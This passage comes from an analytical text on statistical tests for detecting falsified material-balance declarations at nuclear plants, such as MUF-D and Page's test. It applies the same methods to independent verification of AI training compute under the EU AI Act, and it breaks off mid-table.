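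The case against relying on these tests therefore has three premises, each open to challenge: false alarms must be rare, systematic error does not average out, and an honest bias looks like a deliberate one. If all three hold, small falsifications usually go undetected. For example, an operator who overstates each of the 100 drums by 2 units hides 200 units and faces an 18 percent chance of an alarm. A significant result would also show a discrepancy but not its cause.

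### Accepting more false alarms

The mathematics does not require a 5 percent false alarm rate. Lyman argues that this limit is out of date because most people have accepted occasional false alarms at airports for the sake of security since the attacks of September 11, 2001. In Lyman's view, safeguards on civil plutonium should become stricter too.

At the mixed fuel plant, raising the false alarm probability from 5 to 20 percent would increase the chance of detecting an 8 kg loss from 54 to 82 percent. Reaching a 95 percent chance of detection would require a false alarm probability of 46 percent. At the large reprocessing plant, it would require 94 percent, so an alarm would give the inspector almost no information.

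The airport comparison also leaves out how hard an alarm can be to resolve. Staff can search a suitcase in minutes. At a fuel plant in Tokai, the plutonium unaccounted for had reached about 69 kg by 1994, and much of it was probably powder stuck inside the gloveboxes. Measurements of this powder in place had an uncertainty of about 15 percent, or 10 kg if all 69 kg was there, so the IAEA could not rule out the diversion of a significant quantity (8 kg). It wanted the operator to cut the gloveboxes open. The operator refused until the discrepancy became public, then spent $100 million on removing and cleaning old gloveboxes and installing new ones. More than two years later, the unexplained amount was below 10 kg but not below 8 kg. Kuperman and colleagues add that frequent false alarms can lead operators to ignore alarms or switch off the detection system.

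A higher false alarm rate is therefore most useful when following up an alarm is cheap and the second measurement does not have the same systematic error as the first.

### Recalibrating or using another method

Systematic error changes with each new calibration, so averaging over several calibrations reduces it. If the inspector of the 100-item stratum spreads the 30 measurements evenly over four independent calibrations, the detection limit falls from 891 to 766 units. Unlimited recalibration would reduce it only to 719 units, because the operator's systematic error and the random errors would remain in *D*.

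A more accurate method can detect much smaller falsifications. Suppose a stratum of plutonium oxide cans contains 1,000 kg of plutonium and both parties achieve the IAEA's target values. If the operator uses chemical analysis and the inspector checks 30 cans with a neutron counter, the detection limit is about 18 kg. If the inspector also uses chemical analysis, in an independent laboratory, the limit is about 7 kg, which meets the goal. This leaves out the error from taking the samples.

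Tokai also had up to 150 kg of plutonium in scrap, much of it too impure for radiation detectors. With a measurement error of 10 percent, the detection limit for 150 kg is 49 kg, or six significant quantities. The IAEA asked the operator to purify the scrap chemically so that a small sample would represent the whole, and in 1998 it announced a five-year programme to do this.

Measurements from an independent laboratory can also show whose figures are wrong. If they match the operator's, the inspector's detector probably caused the discrepancy. If they match the inspector's, the operator's declarations are wrong, though perhaps by mistake. This only works if the laboratory is independent, and at Rokkasho the IAEA shares one with the operator. Kuperman and colleagues criticise this arrangement because it creates an opportunity for tampering.

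### Looking for signs of falsification

Inspectors can sometimes distinguish a bad calibration from a false entry by using evidence other than the paired differences. The IAEA glossary lists two such checks. Inspectors can watch the operator's measurement procedures, and they can have the operator measure a standard that the agency supplies. If the operator's scale also reads 8 units high on the standard, calibration explains the discrepancy, although an operator who had deliberately misadjusted the scale would look careless rather than dishonest. If the scale reads correctly, the declarations do not match its readings, which points to falsification or a clerical mistake.

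The direction of the discrepancies can also help distinguish falsification from calibration error. If an operator weighs both receipts and product on one scale, a calibration error makes both too high or both too low. An operator who hides a loss by understating the receipts and overstating the product creates discrepancies in opposite directions, which no single calibration error would produce.

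A careful falsifier can imitate a calibration error, but doing so sometimes puts part of the missing material back into MUF. In the earlier example of an operator who understated both inventories, the entry that imitated a bias put back 40 of the 100 missing units. This does not happen if the falsified stratum has its own instrument, because a bad calibration would then bias only that stratum.

Entries that nobody can verify are harder to judge. The glossary uses the term "MUF tuners" for discards, waste transfers and corrections that an operator could use to set MUF to any desired value. In January 2003, Japan reported that over the lifetime of the Tokai reprocessing plant it had measured 206 kg less plutonium than the estimated amount in the spent fuel received there. A few months later it reduced the discrepancy to 59 kg by attributing 106 kg to liquid waste, 12 kg to the metal cladding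 of the fuel and 29 kg to radioactive decay. Kuperman and colleagues question how anyone could know these amounts so precisely, but note that the IAEA has never accused Japan of intending to divert material. The explanation may well be correct, but the balance alone cannot confirm it, because a false waste entry would have reduced the discrepancy just as much.

### Seals, cameras and unannounced visits

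The IAEA supplements measurement with seals and cameras, which help inspectors confirm that nobody has moved or opened an item since the last check. If a drum stays sealed from one inventory to the next, the operator can also use the same figure for it in both, so its measurement error cancels completely in the balance.

Reprocessing plants have used seals on tanks of plutonium solution, and cameras to watch the spent fuel pool and the transfer of fuel to the cell where machines chop it. But according to Kuperman and colleagues, much of such a plant is a maze of pipes, valves, pumps and tanks that seals and cameras cannot cover. A broken seal also does not prove that anyone removed material, since staff may have broken it by accident or in an emergency. According to the glossary, measuring the material ultimately resolves such cases, so the detection limit still applies.

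Unannounced visits make it harder for an operator to prepare for an inspection. The agency usually gives a plutonium plant at least 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection, but it may carry out some inspections without notice. In a scheme developed for fuel fabrication plants, the operator sends operating data to a "mailbox" almost in real time, and inspectors arrive at short notice on randomly chosen dates. The operator therefore has to commit to the figures before knowing whether anyone will check them, and has little time to borrow material from another plant to fill a gap.

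The chance that a visit reveals a diversion need not depend on the plant's throughput. Suppose an illicit withdrawal leaves a trace, such as an extra pipe connection, that is visible for ten days. Inspectors who would recognise it and who arrive on one random day in every 30 have a one-in-three chance of seeing it. If the visit and the material balance are independent, the visit raises the chance of detecting an 8 kg loss at the large reprocessing plant from 6 to 37 percent. Johnson recommended in 2009 that the agency carry out many of its additional checks at Rokkasho during short-notice random inspections. Kuperman and colleagues wrote that, as of 2014, the agency had not put these measures into practice.

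## Small falsifications spread over many periods

An operator who overstates each drum in a shipment of 100 by 2 units will usually pass the D test. If the operator does this with one shipment every month, 2,400 units go missing in a year, well above the single-period detection limit of 891. The inspector could try to detect the loss by adding up the year's results, but whether that works depends mainly on how much the systematic error changes between inspections.

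### Twelve monthly balances

Over *k* periods, a constant falsification grows to *k* times its monthly size. As with the cans on the scale, the variance from random errors grows only in proportion to *k*, while the variance from an unchanged systematic error grows with *k*². If *V_R* and *V_S* are the random and systematic parts of the variance of one month's *D*, the variance of the total is

$$kV_R + k^2V_S \quad\text{(same calibration)}, \qquad k(V_R+V_S) \quad\text{(recalibration every month)}$$

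With 30 drums measured each month, *V_R* is 33,333 and *V_S* is 40,000. The table shows the chance of detecting the 2-unit overstatement with one test of the total at a 5 percent false alarm probability.

| Months added up | Standard deviation, same calibration | Detection | Standard deviation, monthly recalibration | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 271 | 18% | 271 | 18% |
| 3 | 678 | 22% | 469 | 36% |
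| 6 | 1,281 | 24% | 663 | 57% |
| 12 | 2,482 | 25% | 938 | 82% |

Without recalibration, a year of inspections raises the chance of detection by only 7 percentage points, and inspecting forever would raise it only to 26 percent. The false entry and the calibration error each add a fixed amount every month, so more months do not help to separate them. Recalibration makes the calibration error vary while the falsification stays constant. After a year, the smallest overstatement that the inspector can detect with 95 percent probability is 2.6 units per drum with monthly recalibration and 6.8 without.

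The last two columns assume that both parties recalibrate. If only the inspector does, the operator's systematic error of 1.2 units per drum persists in *D*, and the chance of detection after a year is 42 percent. MUF-D does not contain that error, so a test of the year's total MUF-D detects the falsification 50 percent of the time if every other figure in the balance is exact. The remaining limit on detection is the 1-unit error from shared sampling equipment, which recalibrating the inspector's instruments doesn't change.

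Hiding the same loss in the closing inventory would be harder, because the operator would have to maintain the earlier overstatement and add to it every month, whereas shipped drums leave the plant. By the end of March, the overstatement would reach 600 units. The plant's *D* for March would still average only −200, because the opening inventory is already overstated by 400. But the inventory stratum's own *D* would average 600, above its threshold of 445.

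As an alternative to recalibration, *Evaluation of Test- and Estimation Procedures for the Detection of Material Losses* proposes stricter surveillance during an initial interval to make sure that nothing is lost. That interval then serves as a baseline for the constant systematic error. In the drum example, 12 months of unfalsified data would raise the chance of detecting the next year's falsification from 25 to 85 percent, and three months would raise it to 52 percent. The calibration must stay the same throughout, and any falsification already present in the baseline would cancel out when later data are compared with it.

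### The cumulative sum and Page's test

The simplest sequential method is to add each new MUF-D to the total so far. One period's closing inventory is the next period's opening inventory, so it enters the total once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, and it cancels if the inspector uses the same measurements both times. The cumulative sum then contains only the first and last inventories and everything that came in or went out between them. It estimates the total amount missing and is well suited to detecting a steady loss over the whole interval. A loss that starts late is harder to detect because the sum also contains the errors of all the earlier periods.

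Page's test deals with late starts by resetting the running total whenever it would fall below zero. Sandia National Laboratories' *Page’s trend test* gives the rule, written here with *c* for the allowance:

$$P_i = \max(P_{i-1} + y_i - c,\; 0)$$

Here *y* is the latest balance in standard deviations, and the inspector raises an alarm when *P* exceeds a threshold. The allowance *c* is usually half the loss per period that the inspector wants to detect. A small allowance is better for slow losses and a large one for abrupt losses, so inspectors sometimes run one test with each.

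Suppose a loss of about one standard deviation per period begins in period 6, and *c* is 0.5.

| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance | −0.8 | 0.3 | −1.1 | 0.4 | −0.6 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Cumulative sum | −0.8 | −0.5 | −1.6 | −1.2 | −1.8 | −0.6 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| Page's total | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 3.2 |

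If the balances are independent, their cumulative sum after ten periods has a standard deviation of 3.2 and a 5 percent threshold of 5.2. The sum is below this threshold, so it raises no alarm. Page's test with a threshold of 3 raises an alarm in period 10. Without falsification, a few percent of such sequences would cross that threshold.

### Removing the correlation between balances

Successive balances are not independent, however. If the inspector measures a closing inventory too low, that period's MUF-D is too high and the next one is too low. A persistent calibration error instead pushes all the balances in the same direction.

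To remove the correlation, the inspector predicts each balance from the earlier ones and keeps only the difference:

transformed balance = observed balance − value predicted from earlier balances

Dividing this by its standard deviation puts all the periods on the same scale. According to Sandia National Laboratories, alarm thresholds then depend only on the number of periods, and Page's test on the transformed series works well when the inspector doesn't know the loss pattern. The prediction requires the covariance matrix, a table of how the errors in each pair of balances vary together. Burr and Hamada call this matrix the key quantity for the probability of detecting a loss in *Bayesian Updating of Material Balances Covariance Matrices Using Training Data*.

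In effect, the prediction estimates the calibration error from earlier months. After six months without falsification under one calibration, the standard deviation of the next transformed *D* in the drum example is 195 units instead of 271, so a falsification of 200 units that begins in month 7 is easier to detect. But if the operator has falsified from the start, the falsification becomes part of that estimate. On average, 45 percent of the falsification remains in the transformed *D* in month 2, 12 percent in month 7 and 7 percent in month 12.

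*Test Procedures to Detect a Loss of Material* (Avenhaus, Beedgen and Sellinschegg, 1985) compares such tests on a model reprocessing plant that handles 10 tonnes of plutonium a year. The operator closes a balance every five working days, and the tests cover 60 balances without recalibration. The standard deviation of MUF is 4 kg for one period and 154 kg for all 60. If the operator recalibrated every period, the standard deviation for all 60 would be 21 kg.

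The table gives their detection probabilities for a total loss of 30 kg and a total false alarm probability of 5 percent. They assumed that the operator's data were not falsified, so they tested MUF rather than MUF-D.

| Periods with losses | Cumulative sum of MUF | Page's test on MUF | Separate tests of transformed balances | Page's test on transformed balances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | 8.4% | 7.5% | 13.4% | 76.4% |
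| 11–50 | 5.3% | 7.5% | 10.4% | 54.7% |
| 21–60 | 5.1% | 7.5% | 12.2% | 88.9% |
| 10–15 and 35–40 | 6.3% | 7.5% | 58.6% | 91.3% |
| Every fifth period, 1–36 | 6.3% | 7.5% | 19.4% | 83.1% |

Both tests on the original series have a detection probability barely above the false alarm rate, because 30 kg is small compared with a standard deviation of 154 kg. Transforming the balances makes Page's test far more powerful. Testing each transformed balance separately works best when the loss is concentrated in a few periods.

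All the loss patterns in the table start or stop at some point, which creates a change that the transformed tests can detect. A diverter who removed half a kilogram in each of the 60 periods would create no such change. Avenhaus and his co-authors give a formula for the worst pattern, which is almost exactly even. It implies that no test with a 5 percent false alarm probability could detect this loss more than about 7 percent of the time. Recalibrating every period would raise that limit to 42 percent.

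### The Los Alamos study of a mixed-oxide plant

To detect falsified records, the inspector has to apply these methods to MUF-D. *International safeguards for a MOX facility* (Picard and Pillay, 1989) develops the theory for doing so and illustrates it with slow, repeated falsification at a modern plant for mixed plutonium and uranium fuel. Picard and Pillay found that many of the procedures for sequences of MUF can be adapted to MUF-D.

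A companion paper, *Materials Accounting and International Safeguards for MOX Facilities* (Pillay, Picard and Hafer, 1989), shows how much precision the inspector loses at such a plant. It describes a design based on an automated fuel line at Hanford in Washington State, with a throughput of about 2.5 tonnes of plutonium a year. The design has separate balance areas for the feed store, the process and the product store. When the operator closes the balance, the process area contains about 125 kg of plutonium, including 46 kg in finished fuel assemblies.

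The limit of error of MUF for a two-month period is about 2.1 kg. This limit is usually defined as two standard deviations, so the standard deviation of MUF is about 1.05 kg. The standard deviation of MUF-D is more than five times that. The detection limit is therefore about 3.5 kg for a loss when the records are true, but at least 17 kg for a loss hidden by falsification.

Part of the difference comes from the inspector's less precise radiation detectors and limited samples. Another part comes from items that stay in storage. The operator carries their book values from one inventory to the next without measuring them again, so they add no error to MUF. The inspector still has to measure them, because somebody could have removed material and left the book value unchanged. Each measurement adds error to MUF-D.

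Radioactive decay in stored plutonium can also look like a slow diversion if the operator doesn't write it off. Plutonium-241 has a half-life of about 14 years, so 125 kg of plutonium that is 10 percent plutonium-241 would lose about 0.6 kg a year.

Pillay and colleagues conclude that Page's test works with a sequence of MUF-D values, but that its sensitivity is "comparatively poor" when those values have large standard deviations. An earlier study by Pillay, Stirpe and Picard, *International safeguards for an automated MOX (mixed-oxide) fuel fabrication facility* (1988), found that timely detection of both abrupt and slow losses was possible, but that limited inspection resources and the difficulty of measuring large fuel assemblies would make several falsification strategies harder to detect.

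### One annual test or twelve monthly ones

An inspector who closes the balance every month can test each result immediately or wait and test the year's total. *On Subdividing Material Balances in Time and/or Space* (Avenhaus and Jaech, 1981) showed that a single test of the total gives the highest guaranteed detection probability. If the inspector gave some months more weight, the diverter could move the loss to the others. Sandia National Laboratories notes that the paper's analysis covered only random errors, but that Burr and Hamada later reached the same conclusion with systematic errors included.

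The drawback is that the inspector learns nothing until the end of the year. Cochran quotes the IAEA's guideline that detection time should roughly match the time a state needs to turn the material into metal weapon components. An annual test could detect a January diversion long after that time has passed. Frequent balances also help the inspector work out when a loss occurred and are better at detecting a large loss in a single month.

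But an early test is of little use if it rarely detects the loss. Frequent testing also adds false alarms, just as testing many strata does. Under the rule in Avenhaus, Gupta and Singh's *Safeguards Statements Based on Relevant Components of Material Unaccounted For (MUF)* (1972), 12 independent tests, each with a 5 percent false-alarm probability, would give an honest operator a 46 percent chance of at least one false alarm. The monthly thresholds therefore have to be higher.

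The drum example shows the effect, assuming that both parties recalibrate every month. In the last column, the inspector gives half of the 5 percent to the annual test and half to the monthly tests.

| Falsification | Annual test | Monthly tests | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 units every month | 82% | 30% | at least 73% |
| 1,000 units in one month | 28% | 86% | at least 80% |

Compared with the annual test alone, using both tests lowers the probability of detecting the steady falsification by up to 9 percentage points and raises the probability of detecting the abrupt one by at least 52 points.

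A cumulative test that can stop early is another compromise. Avenhaus and colleagues considered a loss of 19.9 kg over two balance periods at their model reprocessing plant. A single test of the whole interval detects this loss 95 percent of the time, while a test that can also raise an alarm after the first period detects it at least 92.6 percent of the time, however the diverter divides the loss between the periods.

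They found no procedure that was best in all circumstances. Statistical theory identifies the most powerful test for a fixed interval, but has no equivalent result for the shortest expected detection time. If testing continued indefinitely, most procedures would eventually raise a false alarm even with an honest operator, so the inspector would have to control the average time until a false alarm instead of the total probability of one. That doesn't suit an inspectorate that has to state at regular intervals whether all the material is accounted for, so they limited the tests to a fixed number of periods. They left the choice of procedure to governments and inspectorates.

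## Independent measurement of AI training compute

To use the D statistic or MUF-D on AI developers, a regulator would need a measurement of training compute that is independent of the developer's. The developer takes the place of the operator, and the regulator takes the place of the inspector. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication. Regulators in some places can already demand the developer's figure, but an independent one is much harder to get.

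### What developers declare

Training compute is a rough guide to what a model can do, and a developer can estimate it before training starts. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives these among the reasons for attaching legal duties to training compute.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it. It must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. A developer whose training compute slightly exceeded the threshold could avoid these duties by declaring a number just below it.

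Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament updated in October 2025. Three weeks later, the EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The threshold dates from 2023. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of it among the Commission's plans for 2026. The threshold was still 10²⁵ in April 2026, and Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to changing it, although tens of models were about to cross it.

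Different definitions of training compute can give very different totals for the same work. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include the computation used to generate synthetic training data, such as text written by a model, unless the data are public. They also include the computation used to generate samples that the developer then discards. Erben and colleagues recommend excluding the computation used to generate data that other models could reuse.

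Suppose a developer uses a model with 405 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) to generate 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The developer then trains another model of the same size on the best 1 trillion. Generating the text takes about 8.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the training takes about 2.4 × 10²⁴. The Commission would count both, for a total of 1.05 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold. The other definition counts only the training compute, 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Two parties using different definitions would disagree by a factor of about four even if both measured perfectly.

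### Two ways to calculate the total

A developer can calculate the number of operations from the model's design. For each token, the model makes a prediction (the forward pass), which takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters (the backward pass) takes about four more. With *P* parameters and *T* training tokens, training compute is therefore

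$$C \approx 6PT$$

The developer can also start from the hardware. If *G* chips run for *L* seconds, each with a theoretical peak of *H* operations per second, then

$$C = G\,L\,H\,U$$

where *U* is the utilisation, the share of the peak that the chips actually achieve.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a language model with 405 billion parameters that it released in 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Meta reported using 30.84 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, with a utilisation of 38 to 43 percent. An H100 can perform at most 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers.

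| Method | Calculation | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters and tokens, simple formula | 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Parameters and tokens, allowing for text length | Detailed count by Erben and colleagues | 4.06 × 10²⁵ |
| Chips and hours, 38% utilisation | 30.84 million × 3,600 × 989 trillion × 0.38 | 4.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Chips and hours, 43% utilisation | 30.84 million × 3,600 × 989 trillion × 0.43 | 4.7 × 10²⁵ |

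The simple formula omits most of the computation for attention, the step in which a model relates the tokens of a text to one another. This computation grows with the length of the text, but the omission is small here because Meta trained mainly on texts of about 8,000 tokens and used texts of 131,000 tokens for only about 5 percent of the training.

The hardware estimates are still 3 to 16 percent above the detailed count, probably because of the hours used. These can include restarts and other time when the chips were reserved but not training, while Meta measured utilisation during training.

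Mistakes are easier to make with other models. In a "mixture of experts", each token passes through only some of the parameters, and the developer must count only those. The hardware method needs the chip's peak speed for the number format used, because a chip can perform about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers. The European Commission counts all operations equally, regardless of precision. A developer who used 8-bit numbers but entered the 16-bit peak, with the same utilisation, would therefore report about half the true total.

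One of the Commission's worked examples suggests how much the two methods' results can differ. For a model with 1 billion parameters, the Commission calculates 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP from 370,000 H100 hours at an assumed utilisation of 50 percent. The parameter formula would give the same result only if the developer had used about 108 trillion tokens, three times as many as for any other model in the annex. Perhaps the true utilisation was much lower, or the chips also ran other models during training.

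### The 30 percent margin

The European Commission lets developers estimate training compute by any method if the result is, "in the providers' best judgement, accurate within an overall error margin of 30%". Developers must also document their assumptions and the uncertainty. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* describes the accuracy rule more strictly, reporting that estimates must be accurate within 30 percent.

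The 30 percent margin is a share of the reported figure, so a developer who reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could have used up to 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold, and still be within the margin. This can happen with reports as low as about 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The Commission justifies the margin by saying that precise estimates are difficult, for instance before training is complete, but it cites no measurements to support the margin. A regulator therefore can't use it as the standard deviation in a test. The margin limits how much error an honest developer should accept in a reported estimate, and the developer judges whether the estimate meets it. The margin dates from July 2025, and the Commission said it would revise the guidelines when experience or technology made that necessary.

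### Checking one calculation against the other

Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report both calculations so that regulators can check for inconsistencies. For 23 models whose developers had published enough information, the two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a spread of 0.68. They also cite earlier work in which the estimates differed by at most a factor of two. If the spread of 0.68 is a standard deviation, some of the 23 pairs probably differ by more than a factor of two.

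The factor of 1.4 is the only measured error in the study that bears directly on compute estimates. It is large compared with the IAEA target values given earlier, the highest of which was 20.6 percent, for a gamma-ray measurement of depleted uranium. It reflects only the disagreement between the two calculations, so if both are wrong in the same direction, the true error is larger.

They can easily be wrong together, because utilisation usually depends on the same inputs as the parameter formula. Erben and colleagues define it as the number of tokens processed per second divided by the most that the hardware could process with that model. Over a whole training run, this means

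$$U = \frac{6PT}{G\,L\,H}$$

Substituting this into the hardware formula gives 6*PT* again, regardless of the number of chips and hours. A developer who calculates utilisation this way reports the same estimate twice, so agreement between the two figures is no evidence that either is right.

The regulator can still use the hardware data to check whether the implied utilisation is believable. For Llama 3.1 405B, the simple formula gives 35 percent, which is within the 20 to 60 percent that language models typically achieve. But with the same chips and hours, a developer could declare anything from 2.2 × 10²⁵ to 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and stay within that range.

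The study recommends combining the two estimates by taking their harmonic mean, which would make falsification easier because the harmonic mean is always closer to the smaller figure. Suppose a developer reports an honest hardware estimate of 4 × 10²⁵ and a false parameter estimate of 5 × 10²⁴. The harmonic mean is 8.9 × 10²⁴, which is below the EU threshold, while the ordinary average is 2.25 × 10²⁵, which is above it. The discrepancy might not be flagged either, because the estimates differ by a factor of eight and the study's example of an implausible discrepancy is a factor of more than ten. A regulator would do better to use the higher estimate until the developer explains the difference.

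A careful falsifier would alter both estimates so that they still agree. Suppose the true total is 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the developer divides both the token count and the chip-hours in its records by five. Both methods then give 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and agree as well as they did before. An error common to both figures cancels in the difference, as with shared sampling equipment at a nuclear plant. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing a developer's own estimates cannot detect fraudulent reporting, and that direct verification would require the regulator or a trusted third party to have access to the hardware.

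### Possible second measurements

A useful second measurement has to come from an instrument or record that the developer cannot alter, and it has to be convertible into a number of operations.

| Second measurement | What it measures | Who controls the instrument | Main uncertainty in converting it to FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rental records | Chips and hours | Cloud company | Utilisation and number format |
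| Power sensors in the chips | Power used by each chip | Developer or cloud company | Operations per unit of energy |
| Site electricity meter | Energy used by the whole site | Data-centre or electricity company | Cooling and other work at the site |
| Network monitoring | Data sent between chips | Whoever runs the cluster | Computation between transfers |
| Performance tests | What the finished model can do | Regulator | Efficiency of the training method |
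| Re-running a sample | Operations in part of the training | Regulator, if it has its own chips | Whether the developer supplied the true inputs |

Erben and colleagues discuss most of these methods but give no error figures for them. Training compute also has no counterpart to the IAEA's target values. The calculations below show where the errors would come from, but only trials on known workloads could establish how large they are.

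### Chips and hours

Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which record how many chips each customer has and for how long, for billing. If the regulator obtained those records directly, it would have a figure for chip-hours that did not pass through the developer.

Chip-hours give an upper limit on training compute. The 30.84 million chip-hours for Llama 3.1 405B correspond to 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations at full utilisation, nearly three times the simple estimate. If the regulator knew only that utilisation was between 20 and 60 percent, and considered every value equally likely, its estimate would have a relative standard deviation of 29 percent even if it counted the chips exactly.

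Even so, the records can expose a large understatement. A developer with the same chip-hours who declared less than 10²⁵ FLOP would be implying utilisation below about 9 percent. Understatement is harder to detect for a model closer to the threshold. If a developer used 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40 percent utilisation and declared 9.9 × 10²⁴, the implied utilisation would be 26 percent, which is ordinary.

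Using utilisation figures from the developer's logs would make the estimate more precise but reintroduce any errors or falsifications by the developer. The cloud company may have its own data on how busy the chips were, but Erben and colleagues note that current tools cannot separate the utilisation of several processes that share a chip, so training and other work could appear as a single figure.

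A cloud company is independent only if it has no stake in the result. Google both develops models and rents out chips, so its billing records for its own models would come from the same company as the declaration. A developer can split its training among several cloud companies, and a regulator that sees only one company's records would underestimate the total. About three quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so EU regulators would need voluntary disclosure or cooperation from other governments.

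In a cluster of 100,000 chips, hardware fails about every half hour, and Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators accept averages for the whole run instead of a log for each chip. That would be easier for the developer but would leave the regulator with one total and no separate items to sample.

### Electrical power

Erben and colleagues suggest estimating chip-hours from the energy used during training. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 30.84 million chip-hours at that power use about 21.6 gigawatt-hours. Because the chips cannot exceed 700 watts for long, a regulator who measured 21.6 gigawatt-hours at the chips could conclude that they had run for at least 30.84 million hours in total.

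The sensor in the chip measures the right thing, but its readings pass through software that the developer or cloud company runs. The electricity company's meter is outside the developer's control, but it covers the whole site, including cooling, storage, network equipment and chips doing other work. If a site trains one model while serving another to customers, the meter shows only their combined electricity use.

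The regulator then has to convert energy into operations. A chip that does twice as many operations per second in 8-bit as in 16-bit arithmetic does not use twice the power, so the same energy can correspond to very different numbers of operations. Testing a power sensor against a laboratory meter would therefore establish only the error in the energy measurement. To establish the error in the training compute, someone would have to measure the energy used by training runs with a known number of operations, on the same type of chip and in the same number format.

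The AI Act already requires developers to document the energy consumption of their models, and some companies publish environmental reports. Erben and colleagues mention both as possible sources of data, but developers prepare these documents themselves, and the Act accepts estimates of energy consumption. If a developer calculated the energy from its own chip-hours, comparing the two figures would not help verify the chip-hours. An independent check would require a meter reading from someone else.

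### Network traffic

Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data over fast connections. A cloud company can observe the volume and timing of these exchanges without reading their content. Erben and colleagues list such traffic among the data that could help regulators classify a workload and estimate its size.

Traffic between chips is better suited to showing that training took place than to measuring how much. In one common arrangement, groups of chips each hold a copy of the model, process different texts and then exchange the proposed changes to the parameters. The size of this exchange depends on the number of parameters, so if the developer doubles the amount of text that each group processes between exchanges, the computation between exchanges doubles but the size of each exchange does not change. Other arrangements also send intermediate results between chips,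 and that traffic does grow with the amount of text. To convert traffic into FLOP, the regulator would therefore need to know how the developer had divided the work, which it would normally learn from the developer.

The network equipment belongs to whoever runs the cluster, so for a developer with its own data centre, the traffic records are no more independent than its chip logs unless the regulator installs its own monitoring equipment.

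### Testing the model

A regulator can also estimate training compute from the model's performance. Larger training runs generally produce models that predict text better, so unusually good results for the declared compute could mean that the developer understated it. The regulator can run the tests itself and needs no logs.

Developers keep finding ways to train better models with less computation, so a model that performs better than its declared compute predicts may reflect either a more efficient method or a falsified declaration. Compute also predicts average performance over many tasks better than performance on any one task. Erben and colleagues propose using models that outperform their declared compute to decide which declarations to investigate. Comparing performance with declared compute seems much better suited to this than to measuring total compute.

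### Re-running part of the training

The closest equivalent to re-measuring a drum would be to repeat a small part of the training. Developers regularly save a model's parameters in a file called a checkpoint. The regulator could choose two successive checkpoints at random, obtain the data and settings the developer says it used between them, and repeat that stretch on its own chips. If the repeated training produces the second checkpoint, the declared inputs can account for the change, and the regulator can count the operations directly. If the developer had left half the data out of its declaration, the repeated training would probably not produce the second checkpoint.

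The match would not be exact, because computers round numbers, so chips that add the same numbers in a different order get slightly different results. The regulator would first have to measure how large these differences normally are. Re-running a small sample would take a manageable amount of computation. For 1 percent of the training of Llama 3.1 405B, it would take 3.8 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 11 days on 1,000 H100 chips at 40 percent utilisation.

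Access is a bigger obstacle because the regulator would need the model's parameters, design and training data. Developers may consider even the architecture and dataset size too sensitive to disclose, which is one reason Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulation. They also describe a 2023 proposal by Yonadav Shavit in which chips would log their activity, regulators would inspect the logs, and a register would track the chips from the factory. The logs would be independent if the developer could not alter them, but the study concludes that the necessary technology does not exist yet.

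Re-running also depends on the developer handing over the complete sequence of checkpoints. A developer could present a partly trained model as the starting point, and every later stretch would still pass when re-run. The regulator would have to check that the first checkpoint contained only random starting values, or trace it back to an earlier model whose training compute it had already verified.

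## Applying the tests to compute declarations

No published regime applies the D statistic or MUF-D to training compute, and Krawec (2026) notes in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* that no international regulatory body for AI exists. The examples here show how the method would work, using published measurements of error sizes where they exist and assumptions elsewhere.

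### One training run

Errors in compute estimates grow with the size of the run, so it makes sense to compare the two parties' figures as a ratio. Taking logarithms turns the ratio back into a difference:

$$d = \ln I - \ln O$$

*O* is the developer's declaration and *I* is the regulator's estimate. The order is the reverse of the earlier one because a developer hides compute by declaring too little.

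If the declaration has an error of 5 percent and the regulator's estimate has an error of 15 percent, the standard deviation of *d* is √(0.05² + 0.15²), or 0.158. At a 5 percent false alarm probability, the threshold is 1.645 × 0.158 = 0.26, so the regulator raises an alarm if its estimate is more than 1.30 times the declaration. The detection limit is 3.29 × 0.158 = 0.52, which corresponds to a factor of 1.68. A developer who declares just under the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would have to use almost 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP before the regulator had a 95 percent chance of detecting the excess.

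The last column of the table returns to the developer who used 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and declared 9.9 × 10²⁴.

| Error of the regulator's check | Alarm if the ratio exceeds | Factor detected with 95% probability | Chance of detecting 1.5 × 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
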